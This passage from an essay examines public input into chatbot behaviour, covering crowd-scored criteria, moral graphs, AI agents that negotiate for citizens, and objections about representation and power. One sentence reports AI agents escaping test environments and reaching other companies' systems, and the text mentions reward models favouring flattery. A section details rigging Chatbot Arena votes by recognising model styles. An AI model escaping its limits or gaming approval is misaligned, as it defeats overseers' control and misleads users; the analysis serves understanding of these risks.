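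Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two new answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better than they predicted individual choices, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. A shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, did equally well, although Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

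Another advantage of readable criteria over a reward model is that the public can at least object to what it reads. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, explain that reward models learn from millions of judgments and can pick up unintended biases, such as favoring flattery. They try to translate what a reward model has learned into written criteria.

The moral graph handles disagreement differently. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial on divisive subjects, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks for advice about abortion. Participants described the values they thought should guide the answer, and others judged which of those values were wiser in that situation. Nearly nine in ten participants felt the process represented them well. The values of women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, even though no one had named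 these women as experts beforehand. A simple count of opinions would be unlikely to produce this result.

### AI agents as representatives

Few people have time to take part in many consultations. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on their behalf. An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. These agents resemble the "algorithmic representatives" of the Pittsburgh food-donation project, but they negotiate with one another instead of voting.

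In the experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an AI agent in their place, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred agents to the single AI. Direct participation also scored higher than the single AI on satisfaction and fairness, and the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. However, people who took part directly spoke only with AI agents playing invented characters, so the study did not compare agents with a real debate among citizens.

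Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI simulated the people as well. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched a person's wishes. For example, if someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settled on 25 for each priority, 20% of the budget would be misplaced and the match would be 80%. People had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to name exact figures. Speaking later also helped, as did having an agent based on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models. Exaggerating the figures worked less well than stating them honestly, which is encouraging. But if better models and cleverly worded instructions give people more influence, those who can afford such models or know how to write such instructions will have an advantage. A public process would have to give everyone the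 same model and limit the length of messages.

Simulated citizens may also be too agreeable. When the agents had to draft a policy in words, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. A developer who tested a consultation only on simulated people could easily conclude that the public was not divided.

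### Rigged votes on chatbot rankings

Public votes already influence chatbots' reputations. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of this kind, a visitor enters a question, sees two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The site calculates each chatbot's score from these votes with a Bradley-Terry model. A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their fans have a reason to cheat.

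Anonymity is supposed to prevent this, but models have recognisable styles. In 2025, security researchers working with the site's developers reported that they could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. An attacker could keep entering questions and vote only when the target model appeared. In an offline copy of the ranking, about a thousand votes were enough to change models' positions. Another team replayed around 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could move a model up. The rigged votes did not have to involve that model, because a rival's defeat also changes the order. Neither experiment showed that anyone had rigged the live ranking.

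A few hundred votes can move a model up several places in a ranking. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and an attacker adds 500 wins. Its share of wins rises from 50% to 52.4%, which adds about 17 points to its rating on the usual scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. If the three models ranked just above it are all within 10 points, it overtakes them.

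Community Notes faces the same threat, and comparing it with Chatbot Arena shows the importance of choosing who votes. Chatbot Arena already chooses the pairs at random, but an attacker can keep asking for new ones until the target appears. An attacker can't do this with X's population sample, because X decides whom to ask. A chatbot ranking could also invite a random selection of registered users to vote. It would collect fewer votes, but each would be harder to fake.

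### Where chatbots differ from feeds

Tournesol's contributors have compared only about 35,000 videos, and a video stays the same after people have judged it. A chatbot generates new answers, and even a 50-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10^150 forms, most of them nonsense. Bareilles and colleagues point out that scoring each possible answer separately would require an impractical number of parameters. People therefore can't approve a chatbot's answers one by one, as raters do with notes. They can judge only examples or rules, and the model has to generalise from them.

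That step introduces its own errors. A rule such as "be neutral" means little until someone applies it to a question about vaccines or a border dispute, and in practice the AI mostly decides how to apply it. OpenAI found that different AI models interpreted the Spec differently. Two groups of citizens could also write the same rule but want different answers from the AI. One remedy would be to show participants how a model behaves under their rules and let them revise the text. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a similar cycle of repeated drafting, testing and criticism for models that governments commission for their own countries.

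Much of what people ask a chatbot is also private. Everyone who rates a Community Note can read the post, but a stranger cannot judge advice about a divorce without knowing the circumstances, and the person asking may not want to share them. Consultations avoid this problem by using invented prompts, which leave out most of what makes a real conversation difficult. The public also has little claim to decide the tone of a letter that someone wants help with, though its claim is stronger when the answer could hurt someone else. Tournesol's users, by contrast, judge what deserves to reach other people, so those people have a good reason to have a say. Public rules are therefore better suited to limits and defaults than to the content of every answer, and OpenAI combines its default rules with options for personalisation.

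Mistakes can also be much more serious. If X publishes a bad note, raters can take it down within hours. An AI agent that can send money or change files may do irreversible damage before anyone reviews its actions. Anthis and colleagues mention incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped from test environments and gained access to other companies' internal systems. Notes on X typically wait hours for a first verdict, which is far too slow for supervising such agents. Citizens could help decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, but something faster than a crowd has to enforce the decision.

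### Objections to public steering

A fair criticism is that volunteers do not represent the public. Tournesol's trusted users come disproportionately from institutions, and Community Notes attracts committed partisans. The chatbot projects mostly recruited samples instead, which is an improvement, but someone still has to choose which population a sample should represent. Anthropic's participants were all American. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, although people use the company's models worldwide. *Living constitutions* describes commercial models as "fully accountable nowhere" because their makers design them for use everywhere. National models would have a clearer electorate, but a national majority can also write rules that harm a minority. Because recruited panels cost more than volunteers, panels could sensibly set the principles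 while volunteers supply most of the examples, with checks for groups that the volunteers leave out.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. They may share a mistake, or an AI that learns to win approval may have learned to persuade them. The usual reply is to separate values from facts, so that the public decides how cautious a chatbot should be about medical advice, while the advice itself is based on medical evidence. This works for many questions, but it works least well for pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, because people disagree about which claims are settled facts. OpenAI found some of the largest gaps between participants' views and its rules on these topics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score from their crowd is not always better and may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. Developers therefore need tests of accuracy that do not depend on anyone's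 approval, and they should publish the cases where they overruled the public because of those tests.

The objection about power is harder to answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights from its public experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes its participants' answers suggested. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still lists collective alignment among the company's investments. But in each case the company decided what to accept. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

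Companies can reasonably defend keeping a veto, because they are responsible for what their models do and may know about risks that participants cannot see. OpenAI's reviewers, for instance, considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk nobody would notice from ranking four answers to one prompt. This justifies a veto for safety, but not an unexplained one. Before a consultation, a company could promise to adopt every proposal that passes a stated level of support, unless it publishes a specific objection. Participants could then judge the company by how often it objected.

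Community Notes contributors have more power than any of these panels in one respect, because X shows a note to everyone only after they approve it. Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for this power. People in the Google DeepMind experiment rated the AI representatives as fair, but the study describes no real budget that depended on the result.
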